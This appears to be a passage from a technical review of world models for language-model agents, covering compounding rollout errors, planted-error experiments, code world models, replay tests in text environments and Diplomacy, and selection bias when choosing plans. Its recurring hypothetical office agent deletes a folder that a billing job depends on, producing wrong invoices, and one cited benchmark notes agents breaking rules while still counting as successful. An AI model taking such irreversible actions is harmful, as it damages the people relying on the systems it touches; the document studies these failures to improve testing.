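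For the office agent, a useful metric would check at each step whether the predicted drive still has the price tables where the billing job reads them. The test would have to include rollouts in which the agent deletes or moves the folder, because a model that copied the starting state would get a perfect score on all the others.

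## Experiments that plant an error or change how the rollout is produced

A world model's accuracy usually falls as its rollouts get longer, but this doesn't show that early errors cause the later ones. A state ten steps away may be harder to predict than the next one. Comparing free-running with true-input prediction, as the Diplomacy study did, only partly separates these explanations. True-input prediction also gives the model new information at every step, which would help even if early errors had no effect on later predictions. To isolate that effect, researchers can change how the model produces the rollout while keeping its information the same, or plant a false fact and measure its effect on later predictions.

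### Predicting one state from different distances

Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Chicago and Intuit both planted errors and changed how the rollout was produced in their October 2026 work on structured reasoning. They used three simulated environments: ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments; Jericho, a collection of text adventures such as Zork; and CEO-Bench, which simulates a company whose manager sets prices, capacity and spending each week.

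Their tests have fixed targets, such as the state of the company in week 30. For that target, a one-step prediction starts from the real history up to week 29, and a ten-step prediction starts from week 20 and includes the ten weeks of actions in between. The one-step and ten-step scores therefore cover the same weeks, so a difference between them can't come from some weeks being harder to predict. It can still come from the ten-step prediction starting with older information, so the researchers also compared several ways of getting from week 20 to week 30.

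Recursive prediction makes ten calls and direct prediction makes one. Structured reasoning also makes one call, but it writes out the intermediate steps. The model first summarises the current state as a list of named facts. It then writes the changes each action causes, and an ordinary program applies them to the list. For the office agent, the list might include "price tables: in the old folder", and the deletion would change this entry to "deleted". The program copies all the other facts forward, so the model can't lose one by failing to repeat it. No predicted state becomes the input to a new call, but the model writes each change after the earlier ones in the same text, so an early mistake can still affect later changes.

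Wang and colleagues also trained recursive and direct models that work from a written list of facts. All five model types started from the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. In the table, the ScienceWorld score measures how many facts the model gets right, and the CEO-Bench score measures how closely it predicts cash, subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues. The Jericho score, BLEU, measures overlap in wording with the reference text. Higher is better for all three.

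| Method | ScienceWorld, 1 step | ScienceWorld, 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | CEO-Bench, 10 steps | Jericho, 1 step | Jericho, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, raw observations | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 38.0 | 15.1 |
| Direct, raw observations | 97.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 74.8 | 31.3 | 20.2 |
| Recursive, written state | 93.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 72.2 | 24.7 | 23.1 |
| Direct, written state | 91.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 78.5 | 22.4 | 22.0 |
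| Structured reasoning | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |

On ScienceWorld, adding a written state helped more than avoiding recursion. At ten steps, recursive models that used raw observations gained 6 points from switching to direct prediction, and 12 from keeping recursion but adding a written state. Part of the 12-point gain may come from training, because the models with a written state learned from GPT-5.2 examples that the others did not receive. On CEO-Bench, adding a written state improved the recursive model by only 2 points at ten steps.

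Recursion from raw observations did best on Jericho at short horizons. After five steps, its prediction of the game's score was off by 1.04 points, compared with 1.41 for structured reasoning. After 20 steps, its error was 4.69 points, compared with 2.20 for structured reasoning. The models with a written state predicted wording almost as accurately after 20 steps as after one, but even after one step they were far less accurate than recursion from raw observations.

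### How much of the decline comes from feedback

Direct prediction doesn't feed the output of one call into the next, but its accuracy also falls as it predicts further ahead. With raw observations, the direct model lost 17 points over ten steps on ScienceWorld, and the recursive model lost 21. On CEO-Bench, the direct model lost 14 points and the recursive model lost 22.

Even this comparison mixes the effect of feeding predictions back into the model with the effect of different training. The recursive model was trained only on one-step predictions, while the direct model was trained on many horizons. At a horizon of one, recursive and direct prediction from raw observations are the same task, a single call with a single action, but the direct model scored 7 points lower on Jericho and 3 points lower on CEO-Bench.

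Wang and colleagues trained three matched pairs of models on CEO-Bench. The models in each pair had the same data and training method, but only one was recursive. Averaged over all horizons, the non-recursive model was better by 0.8 points with raw observations. With a written state, where the non-recursive model used structured reasoning, its advantage was 2.3 points after training on the GPT-5.2 examples and 3.1 points after adding reinforcement learning.

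The average of 0.8 does not show that recursion was better up to five steps and worse from seven steps on. At ten steps, it was 4.5 points behind. In the third pair, the gap grew from 0.6 points at one step to 4.7 at five, then stopped widening and was 4.5 at ten. Between one step and ten, the recursive model in that pair lost 20 points and the model without recursion lost 16, so most of the decline occurred even without recursion.

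Avoiding recursion does not guarantee a slow decline either. A model trained to use structured reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, without first training on the GPT-5.2 examples, fell from 92.0 at one step to 29.0 at ten. The choice of prompt made little difference to GPT-5.2 itself, which had no further training and averaged 79.5 with the recursive prompt, 79.2 with the direct one and 80.2 with structured reasoning.

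Writing only the changes to the state helped untrained models a little. On 500 ScienceWorld examples, GPT-5.2 got a fact score of 62.5 when it listed changes and 59.7 when it rewrote the whole state after each action. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 55.6 and 49.9. Each full rewrite gives the model another chance to drop or alter a fact that no action has changed.

A model's score can also fall as the rollout gets longer while its predictions add more information beyond a simple baseline. On CEO-Bench, the baseline of predicting no change in the company scores 90.1 at one step and 59.2 at ten. The recursive model with raw observations beat this baseline by 2 points at one step and by 11 points at ten.

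### A planted cash loss

To follow a single error, Wang and colleagues edited the written state of 67 simulated companies, adding the false claim that an outside shock was costing the company $5,000 a week. They kept the future actions the same and measured how many points the score fell compared with an unaltered rollout. The table shows this loss at five of the ten horizons, and the average over all ten.

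| Model | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps | 10 steps | Average, 1 to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, written state | 8.0 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Structured reasoning, trained on examples only | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Structured reasoning, full training | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Under recursion, the damage lasted all ten steps but didn't grow steadily. It reached 13.3 points at the third step and then fluctuated. In terms of the drift bound, the planted error behaved as if $L$ were close to 1, where an error neither shrinks nor grows. Structured reasoning halved the damage, and further training removed most of the rest. A false fact about the company's response times, which aren't scored, had almost no effect on any model.

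The recursive model's score fell by a surprising 8 points after one week. For a company with $800,000 in cash, which is close to one of the study's examples, subtracting $5,000 a week should lower the score by only about 0.2 points after one week and 1.6 after ten, since cash is one of four quantities in the score. Unless the test companies had much less cash, the false fact must have done much more to the forecast than subtract $5,000 a week.

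Low damage is a good sign only if a true fact of the same kind would have changed the model's predictions. A model whose predictions didn't depend on news about cash would also have lost nothing in this test. A separate experiment, which tested whether the models' predictions depend on actions, gives some reassurance. The researchers continued the histories of 60 companies in three ways, with aggressive growth, cost cutting or no special direction. Each model received one set of actions and predicted the outcome. After correcting for how similar the outcomes were, only the fully trained version of structured reasoning reliably came closer to the right outcome than to the other two. Its advantage was about 2.4 points on the 100-point scale. The two models with raw observations did worse on this measure than a forecaster that ignores the actions.

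Even the best model underestimated large changes. One company started with $811,000 and spent so heavily on growth that it had $250,000 left after ten weeks. The model forecast that it would have $595,000 left, a loss less than 40% as large as the real one. An agent relying on this forecast would have known that the plan cost money, but not that it threatened the company.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

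A mistake can harm a rollout in two ways. The model may reason correctly from a wrong fact and reach a wrong result, or the mistake may make it less accurate in general. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the second effect with an adding task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake could lower later scores only by causing new mistakes.

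Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models (over 200 billion parameters) were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not what made them fail. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

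Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but models that reason before answering were not. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without reasoning, removing the old answers from the prompt reduced the effect, but asking them to check their work did not fully remove it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning outside arithmetic, in agents working on household tasks, online shopping and research questions.

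Recursive prediction from raw observations allows self-conditioning, because each predicted observation joins the history that the model reads next. Recursive prediction from a written state passes on only the latest state, which may be one reason it declined more slowly on ScienceWorld, although Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation. Self-conditioning may also have contributed to the Diplomacy results, where GPT-6-Sol, at a low reasoning setting, made far more errors on its own flawed boards than on real ones. But a board with missing units is also harder for any model to continue, even without self-conditioning.

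Models that reason well before answering can carry out a long chain of steps in one call without going wrong. In the same study, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. Without reasoning, even the large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 models failed beyond six numbers. These results are for 2025 models on a task with known rules.

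### False claims in a working agent's context

An agent's predictions can influence its later decisions even without a separate lookahead. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied agents that choose an action, predict what it will change and then observe the result. The tasks consist of linked subtasks, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed. A false state is a predicted status that doesn't match the real one.

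In Song and Cai's simulations, the share of steps with a false state or an invalid action rose from 24% at the first step to 39% at the tenth. The simulations used a program that imitates a language model's mistakes. Song and Cai calibrated it on only five real runs of GPT-4o-mini, so the rise may reflect the program's settings more than the behaviour of real agents.

As a remedy, they added a small neural network that had learned from real transitions. The agent sees the network's predictions before it acts, and has to reconsider if its own prediction differs too much from them. Suppose this check detects a fraction $\alpha$ of the false predictions and the agent corrects a fraction $\beta$ of those. The error rate then falls from $p$ to

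$$p(1-\alpha\beta).$$

If the check detects 80% of the errors and the agent corrects 90% of those, 28% of the errors remain. This assumes that the check never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

In a live test with GPT-4o-mini, the method reduced the share of predicted states that were false from 17.6% to 3.5%, but the agent completed all its tasks with or without it. In another live test, the agent had to follow links through a database of facts. Without the added network, 88.8% of its predicted states were false, but it still succeeded 83.3% of the time. In both tests the agent saw the real state after every action, which probably kept most false predictions from doing lasting harm.

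*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that hardware faults sometimes made an agent call a tool incorrectly, but the agent could see that the call had failed and try again. In a rollout, the next observation comes from the same model that made the mistake. If the office agent's model has wrongly predicted that the deleted folder is in a recycle bin, its next predicted screen may well show the folder there.

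Tests with planted errors are also harder to interpret because some agents get a chance to correct the error and others don't. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two agents can receive the same false information and end with the same result, although only one of them saw evidence against it. A test that records only success or failure can't distinguish an agent that ignored the evidence from one that had none.

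*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) suggests that planted errors are still a reasonable substitute for natural ones. Simulated agents received scripted false testimony, and those set to trust the source stayed wrong for the whole simulated week. This harmed them about as much as a false belief that agents had formed by themselves in an earlier experiment.

Real agents can also take a long time to show the effects of a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures to their origin, partly in Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In half of the Who&When runs, the fault entered within the first 18% of the run. The visible symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps and a mean of 17.9 steps later. In most cases the fault first corrupted the agent's knowledge of the task, such as its plan or its belief about what a page contained.

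### Repairing the step that spreads the error

If the visible error is only a symptom, correcting it may not help for long. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2027) treats an agent's steps as a network in which each step can depend on several earlier ones. An error can be in a fact or in a link, which connects a step to an earlier result it relies on. For example, the office agent may wrongly believe that the archive drive holds the current price tables. If it then points the billing job at the archive, the false fact has created a wrong link, and that link will produce more false facts, in this case wrong invoices.

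Let $a$ be the factor by which errors in facts multiply in one step and $b$ the same factor for errors in links. Let $c$ measure how strongly wrong links create false facts, and $d$ how strongly false facts create wrong links. Over many steps, the combined error can grow by a factor of up to

$$\frac{a+b+\sqrt{(a-b)^2+4cd}}{2}$$

per step. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9 and $c$ and $d$ are both 0.2, the result is 1.1. Either kind of error would die out by itself, but together they can grow by 10% per step.

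Song and Cai's method, ReCore, looks for a small connected group of steps whose repair would most reduce this growth factor. They tested it on 50 artificial networks with planted errors. After each repair, the remaining errors spread for up to 32 more steps.

| Repair | Steps repaired, on average | Error after 4 steps | Error after 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest visible error | 1.0 | 99.0 | 185.2 |
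| The five largest errors | 5.0 | 46.6 | 107.6 |
| The largest error and its neighbourhood | 18.3 | 27.5 | 92.8 |
| The visible chain of damage | 7.3 | 4.9 | 61.1 |
| ReCore | 8.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

Following the visible chain of damage worked slightly better than ReCore at first, but the errors it missed grew again. But the comparison favours ReCore because the simulation spreads errors by the same equations that ReCore uses to choose its repairs. ReCore also received the error's size at every step, which a real agent would not know.

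Without those sizes, ReCore included the labelled mistake in 80% of 30 failed runs from Who&When, compared with 60% for the neighbourhood method. The test didn't check whether repairing the mistake would have saved the task. The labels are also open to dispute. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 88 failed Who&When runs and agreed with the labelled step in only 45% of them. It placed the origin earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps.

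### Rollouts run as code

Some methods limit drift by bringing outside information into the rollout, such as real search results or tutorials. Others have a language model write a program that calculates the next state, then run that program at every step. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) presented this as a general framework. A correct program adds no error at any step, so a rollout of 100 steps is as reliable as a rollout of two.

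Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared simulating three toy worlds with code written by a language model and having the model predict each state directly. One world simulates a software team's backlog, technical debt and bugs, another a shared orchard, and the third a queue of patients. A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, did both tasks from the same rules. Its programs reproduced all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps exactly, while its direct predictions reproduced none. When predicting directly, the model made its first mistake on average at step 1.4 in the software world, 2.0 in the patient queue and 11.2 in the orchard. The programs ran at about 15,000 steps per second, compared with one step every three seconds for direct prediction.

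The score of 24 to 0 overstates the strength of the evidence. The model wrote only one program per world, and a correct program gets all eight of that world's rollouts right, so the test covers only three programs. A larger model that reasons before answering would probably have stayed accurate longer than this one when predicting directly. Six of the eleven researchers work for Quome, whose software they tested.

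"Verified" here means only that a program runs and meets certain declared conditions, such as that a queue never has a negative length. When a weaker model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, every one passed this check, but none handled all the cases correctly.

Stronger evidence comes from games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game and records of a few games played at random. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, calculates the next position and recognises the end of the game. The researchers turned each recorded move into a test, and the model revised the program until it passed every test or the budget ran out. A standard tree search then used the program to look ahead. The language model also wrote functions to estimate the value of the positions where the search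 stops.

This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers invented four of the games, so Gemini could not have learned them from its training data. For the five games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, the model wrote another function that guesses the hidden state from what the player has seen. The tests for this function can show that a guess is possible, but not that it is likely.

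A program can try thousands of continuations in the time a language model needs for one, so the results reflect a much deeper search as well as a better world model. They don't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding compounding error, but they do show that long simulated games can be good enough for choosing moves.

### Programs with a wrong or missing rule

A program that has to discover its rules from observation is much less reliable, and if the rules are wrong, its errors can compound as they do in a neural network. *Mind-Studio* generated programs that imitate Atari games from recorded play and a short description of each game. On Montezuma's Revenge, each action was held for eight video frames, and the program correctly predicted where the player would end up for 48.7% of the actions the agent chose, compared with 0.3% for an earlier code-based method. The simpler PatchWorld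 program also lost accuracy faster over five steps than a prompted language model did.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) added a tiebreak rule based on the remaining pieces to a small army game. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of the games between competent ones. A world-model program without the rule can pass every test based on random games, and it remained more than 98% accurate on the positions that its own search visited. But an agent that planned without the rule won only 40.4% of its games against an agent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both had them.

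Suppose the missing rule comes up in a fraction $r$ of random games. The chance that it appears in none of $N$ test games is

$$(1-r)^N.$$

With $r=0.025$, this probability is 78% for ten test games and 8% for 100. Multiplying it by the loss in win rate, 9.1 percentage points, gives the expected loss from relying on the test, which is about 7 points with ten games and less than 1 with 100.

More test games make someone more likely to notice the gap, but they may not fix it. Aguilar Martín showed two OpenAI models examples of the missing rule in action. Both models reliably translated the written rules into code, but neither inferred the missing rule and added it to the program. Adding the rule to the description worked better than adding examples.

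The office agent could face the same problem. If nobody tells the model that the billing job reads from the old folder, its program will show invoices still going out after the folder is deleted, whatever the horizon. Running the program again will give the same answer, so comparing rollouts can't reveal the mistake. Random tests are unlikely to find it either, because they would have to delete that particular folder and then start the billing job.

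Testing the plans that the agent prefers is more efficient. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín built a game with hidden information and a program that guesses the hidden state incorrectly in one crucial situation. The program passed all 8,156 checks from random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault. The office agent's program would need a similar test, in which someone deletes the folder on a copy of the shared drive and then runs the billing job.

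## Plans made inside a language model and then carried out in the real environment

A researcher can use a copy of the shared drive to check a whole plan, as well as a single prediction like the result of the billing job. The agent first carries out its task inside the world model, choosing each next action based on the predicted result of the previous one. The researcher then resets the real environment to the same starting point and replays the recorded actions in order.

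Replay is a stricter test than ordinary use because the agent can't change course when a real result differs from the predicted one. It is a good test for plans like the office agent's, where the first action is irreversible, so replanning comes too late.

### Replays in four text environments

Yixia Li, Hongru Wang and colleagues trained world models for five text environments in *From Word to World*, which they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. ALFWorld has household tasks, SciWorld (their name for ScienceWorld) has laboratory experiments, TextWorld has quests through connected rooms, WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of thousands of online services. Each StableToolBench task is a single call, so the researchers could not use that environment for replays.

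The researchers let GPT-4o act in the first four environments and recorded 40,000 runs in each, except WebShop, where they recorded 70,000. They kept the failed runs. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next response. When they instead gave GPT-4o examples in the prompt, its accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 examples and stayed far below that of the fine-tuned models.

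Seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then attempted the test tasks in the real environment and inside the models. The main measure is

$$\text{consistency ratio}=\frac{\text{success rate on replay}}{\text{success rate when acting directly}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means agents did as well with plans made inside the model as with real feedback at every step. The table shows the Qwen model's results, averaged over the seven agents. One-step accuracy is the percentage of responses the model predicted word for word from true inputs.

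| Environment | One-step accuracy | Success acting directly | Success inside the model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The Llama model's ratios were 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76. The paper gives the model's average success on SciWorld replays as 30.52%, but the seven agents' results average about 40.5%. The printed ratio of 0.89 fits the higher figure, so 30.52% is probably a misprint.

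One-step accuracy did not reliably predict success on replay. TextWorld had lower accuracy than WebShop but a much higher ratio. If errors were independent, 70.6% accuracy would leave only 3% of ten-step rollouts free of mistakes, yet 92% of TextWorld plans worked. Many of the model's mistakes on TextWorld were harmless. For example, when an agent examined a wooden door, the model wrote that it "looks well-built" and the real game described it differently, but the key still opened it. On WebShop, the uncertain text includes the products a search returns, and the agent has to click on one of them. If that product is missing from the real results, the rest of the plan fails.

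These are encouraging results for rollouts of many steps, but they come from models that learned one environment from tens of thousands of runs.

### What the consistency ratio hides

The ratio counts finished tasks, so it doesn't directly measure whether the predicted states were right. A plan can succeed even if the model got half the rooms wrong, as long as the agent never needed those rooms. A plan can also finish its task and still cause damage. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of kitchen tasks, separates immediate failures from latent ones, because an agent can have a perfect success rate while breaking rules in ways that matter only later. If the office agent's task were to free some space and merge the time sheets, deleting the folder would count as a success on replay too.

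Averages also hide errors in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini finished every TextWorld quest inside the Qwen model but only 69% of them on replay, so the Qwen model overestimated its success rate. On SciWorld, the Qwen model underestimated the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 46% inside the model and 58% on replay. Even for one agent, a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the same tasks succeeded both times.

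A ratio can also be high when few tasks succeed. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 1.00 on ALFWorld because it succeeded on 7.7% of tasks both ways. With the Llama model, its ratio was 1.27, a difference of about four games out of 200.

The world models also had a large advantage in ALFWorld and SciWorld, where their one-step accuracy was highest. The researchers gave them the hidden starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards and rooms the agent had not visited. They argue that this suits training, where a designer can generate any starting state. But an agent planning in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have this information, and neither would its world model. The equivalent advantage for the office agent would be a world model that already had the billing job's settings file. The ratios of 0.96 and 0.91 therefore show only that a language model can keep track of a world over many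 steps when it is given the hidden state at the start. The ALFWorld ratios stayed high in new room layouts (0.94) and new types of room (0.96), but the model received the hidden state there as well.

TextWorld is better evidence on this point because the model had no such list, but its tasks are easy. The instructions in the published example tell the agent to open the trunk, take the key, unlock the door and go east, and most agents succeeded almost every time when acting directly.

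### Agents unlike the one in the training data

The world models learned from GPT-4o's behaviour, and their consistency was lowest for GPT-4o-mini. With the Qwen model, GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratios were 0.70 on SciWorld, 0.71 on TextWorld and 0.16 on WebShop. The researchers attribute this to weaker agents taking odd actions that lead to states rare in the training data.

To test whether more varied training data helps, one SciWorld model was trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. For four other agents, the average ratio rose from 0.83 with the first model to 0.91 with the second. Most of this increase came from GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 because its success on replay rose from 6% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on replay fell from 52% to 46%, and the four agents' average hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Averaging the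 ratios counts every agent equally, however few its successes, so it makes the benefit of varied data look larger than it was.

### Anchoring a rollout with real observations

Most of WebShop's difficulty comes from the search step. A search can return almost any selection of products, and no model can predict the list from the query alone. The pages that follow are more predictable, since choosing a size or a colour changes little.

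The researchers therefore started some rollouts from real search results and had the model predict the remaining steps. They call this anchoring, which means adding real observations to a rollout so that it does not depend only on earlier predictions. Anchoring raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 56% to nearly 100%. The result covers one agent on one site, but the improvement is very large for a single real observation.

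Anchoring worked well here because the hardest step to predict was also safe to carry out. Neither searching a shop nor opening the billing job's settings file commits the agent to anything. Anchoring can't help when the agent can learn the missing fact only by taking an irreversible action.

### Checking a purchase before making it

WebShop ends when the agent checks out, so a wrong purchase is final. In another experiment, the agent used the world model to predict the result of each purchase before making it. The agent bought the item if the model predicted success and otherwise kept shopping. The table shows success rates with different limits on the number of these checks.

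| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% |

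Every agent improved at every limit on the number of checks. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance in a test of about 200 tasks, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all seven cases. Raising the limit did not reliably increase the gain, which averaged 4.6 points with up to two checks and 4.2 with up to ten.

The researchers suggest that repeated checking introduces further reasoning errors. Another possible reason is that each check gives a bad purchase a new chance to be approved. If the model wrongly approved 20% of bad purchases, independently each time, an agent that kept proposing them would have a 36% chance of getting one approved within two checks and an 89% chance within ten.

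This experiment is the closest to the office agent's problem, and it needed only a one-step prediction from a real page, so errors could not compound. The model's mistakes also had unequal consequences. A false alarm made the agent keep shopping, while a false approval led to a purchase that the agent would have made anyway. The experiment is good evidence for checking irreversible actions whose effects appear at once, but it provides little evidence about a deletion whose effects appear five steps later.

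### Diplomacy plans that worked only inside the model

In October 2026, Ni, Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of replay in Diplomacy, using the world models from their rollout tests. The agent and its six opponents all followed DipNet, the network that imitates human players. The agent succeeded if, after ten phases, it had at least as many supply centres (the territories that players fight over) as it started with. When it acted directly in the real game, it succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting boards.

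On replay, the agent's recorded orders stayed fixed while the opponents responded to the real board. A perfect world model would also give 65.0% both inside the model and on replay, because DipNet, as used here, always gives the same orders for the same board.

| Orders supplied to the model | World model | Success inside the model | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players' | Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8% | 50.8% |
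| All players' | Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| All players' | GPT-6-Luna | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| All players' | GPT-6-Sol | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Agent's only | Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Agent's only | Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Agent's only | GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| Agent's only | GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |

When the models had to predict the opponents' moves, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time inside three of them, about twice as often as on replay. The plans were also much worse than DipNet's ordinary play with real feedback. A version of DipNet trained by reinforcement learning had similar results, succeeding 85.2% of the time inside the smaller Qwen model and 46.4% on replay.

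The models probably simulated opponents who put up too little resistance, which would make territory easy to hold. In phases where the players' units could interfere with each other, none of the models predicted the next board better than a simple rule that carried out the agent's orders and left everyone else's units in place.

When the models received all players' orders, the bias disappeared or reversed. GPT-6-Luna scored only 18.2% because it often produced an invalid board, which counted as a failure.

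On WebShop, too, the agent succeeded less often inside the Qwen model (21.8%) than in the real environment (30.2%). Broken pages may explain part of this gap. The researchers estimate that in about 10% of cases the model cut off the list of things the agent could click, and in about 5% a long rollout collapsed into repeated text. The agent then could not finish a purchase that would have been possible on the real site.

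Yet the success rate inside the WebShop model was within 2 points of the 20.1% that the same plans achieved on replay, so the model was not too pessimistic about those plans. It underestimated what agents could do by acting directly on the real site, and it led them to worse plans than they carried out there. The comparison with acting directly is relevant to a developer estimating an agent's success rate, while the comparison with replay is relevant to an agent deciding whether to trust a plan. Compared with replay, the Diplomacy models were off by 23 to 44 points when they saw only the agent's orders.

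### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

In these Diplomacy replays, the agent played its normal moves instead of searching for plans that the model rated highly, and the model's predictions for those moves were too optimistic. Choosing the plan with the best prediction from several introduces a further error, even if the model is right on average.

Suppose the office agent has several ways to free up space, each worth 5 points. The model's prediction for each plan is either 2 points too high or 2 points too low, with equal probability. With one plan, the average prediction is 5, which is correct. With two plans, there is a 75% chance that at least one prediction is too high, in which case the agent picks a plan predicted to earn 7 points. In the remaining 25% of cases, both predictions are too low, and the agent picks a plan predicted to earn 3. The prediction for the chosen plan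 therefore averages 6 points, although the plan earns only 5.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is overrated | Average prediction for the chosen plan | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.00 | 5 |
| 2 | 75% | 6.00 | 5 |
| 4 | 94% | 6.75 | 5 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 7.00 | 5 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and only the number of plans changes. Choosing the plan with the highest prediction favours plans that the model overestimates. This is a simple, unintentional form of model exploitation.

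Real plans differ in value, so some of the predicted gain is usually genuine. Suppose the true values of the candidates vary with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ and the model's errors with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If both follow independent normal distributions, the share of the predicted gain from choosing that the agent really receives is

$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

When the model's errors are half as large as the real differences between plans, the agent gets 80% of the gain it expects. When they are equally large, it gets half, and when they are three times as large, it gets 10%. An error that affects all plans equally does not change which plan the agent chooses.

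Ni, Liu and colleagues observed both ends of this range. At each movement phase, their agent proposed up to ten sets of orders, and the world model predicted the next board for each. The agent chose the orders whose predicted board scored highest, based on the number of supply centres plus a small bonus for surviving units. When the model also received the opponents' orders, more candidates led to more supply centres, and with ten candidates the best Qwen3-1.7B model nearly matched the game's own rules program. When the model received only the agent's orders, the agent gained almost nothing from choosing among candidates. When the researchers then raised the number of candidates to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept rising but the real gain did not.

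The predictions in this experiment covered only one phase, so selection alone can cause the problem. Compounding error makes it worse. If the true values have a variance of 1 and each simulated step adds an independent error with a variance of 0.25, the agent receives 80% of the expected gain at a horizon of one, 50% at four and 25% at twelve. A longer horizon can also reveal larger real differences between plans, such as whether the billing job fails, so whether it helps depends on whether those differences grow faster than the error.

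Simulating the chosen plan again gives a fairer estimate if the errors come from random variation between samples, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Another safeguard is to require a minimum predicted advantage before changing the agent's usual action. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that even an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions, so accuracy alone can't justify a choice. In their analysis, the agent follows the model's advice only if the predicted advantage is larger than the most that model error could account for. If rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the model's one-step error in total variation is at most $e$, that limit is

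$$e\,H(H-1),$$

plus an allowance for errors in estimating the advantage. This is twice the limit in the simulation lemma, because the model may overrate one plan and underrate the other. With $e=0.01$, the new plan has to look better by more than 0.3 points at a horizon of six and by more than 3.8 at a horizon of 20. The rule is cautious, and over long horizons it will reject many plans that are in fact better.

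### Confidence during a rollout

An agent could avoid some bad plans if its model signaled when a rollout went wrong. Control methods use disagreement within an ensemble of models as this signal, but training many large language models takes too much compute. The alternative that needs the least compute is the probability a language model assigns to its own output.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, used this signal to decide which predictions an agent should see. Their system, WorldEvolver, calculates

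$$q=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token in the predicted observation and $n$ is the number of tokens. If $q$ is below a threshold, the agent acts without the prediction. In a preliminary test, unreliable predictions made the agent's choices worse than having no predictions at all, while perfect ones improved them, so filtering has something to gain.

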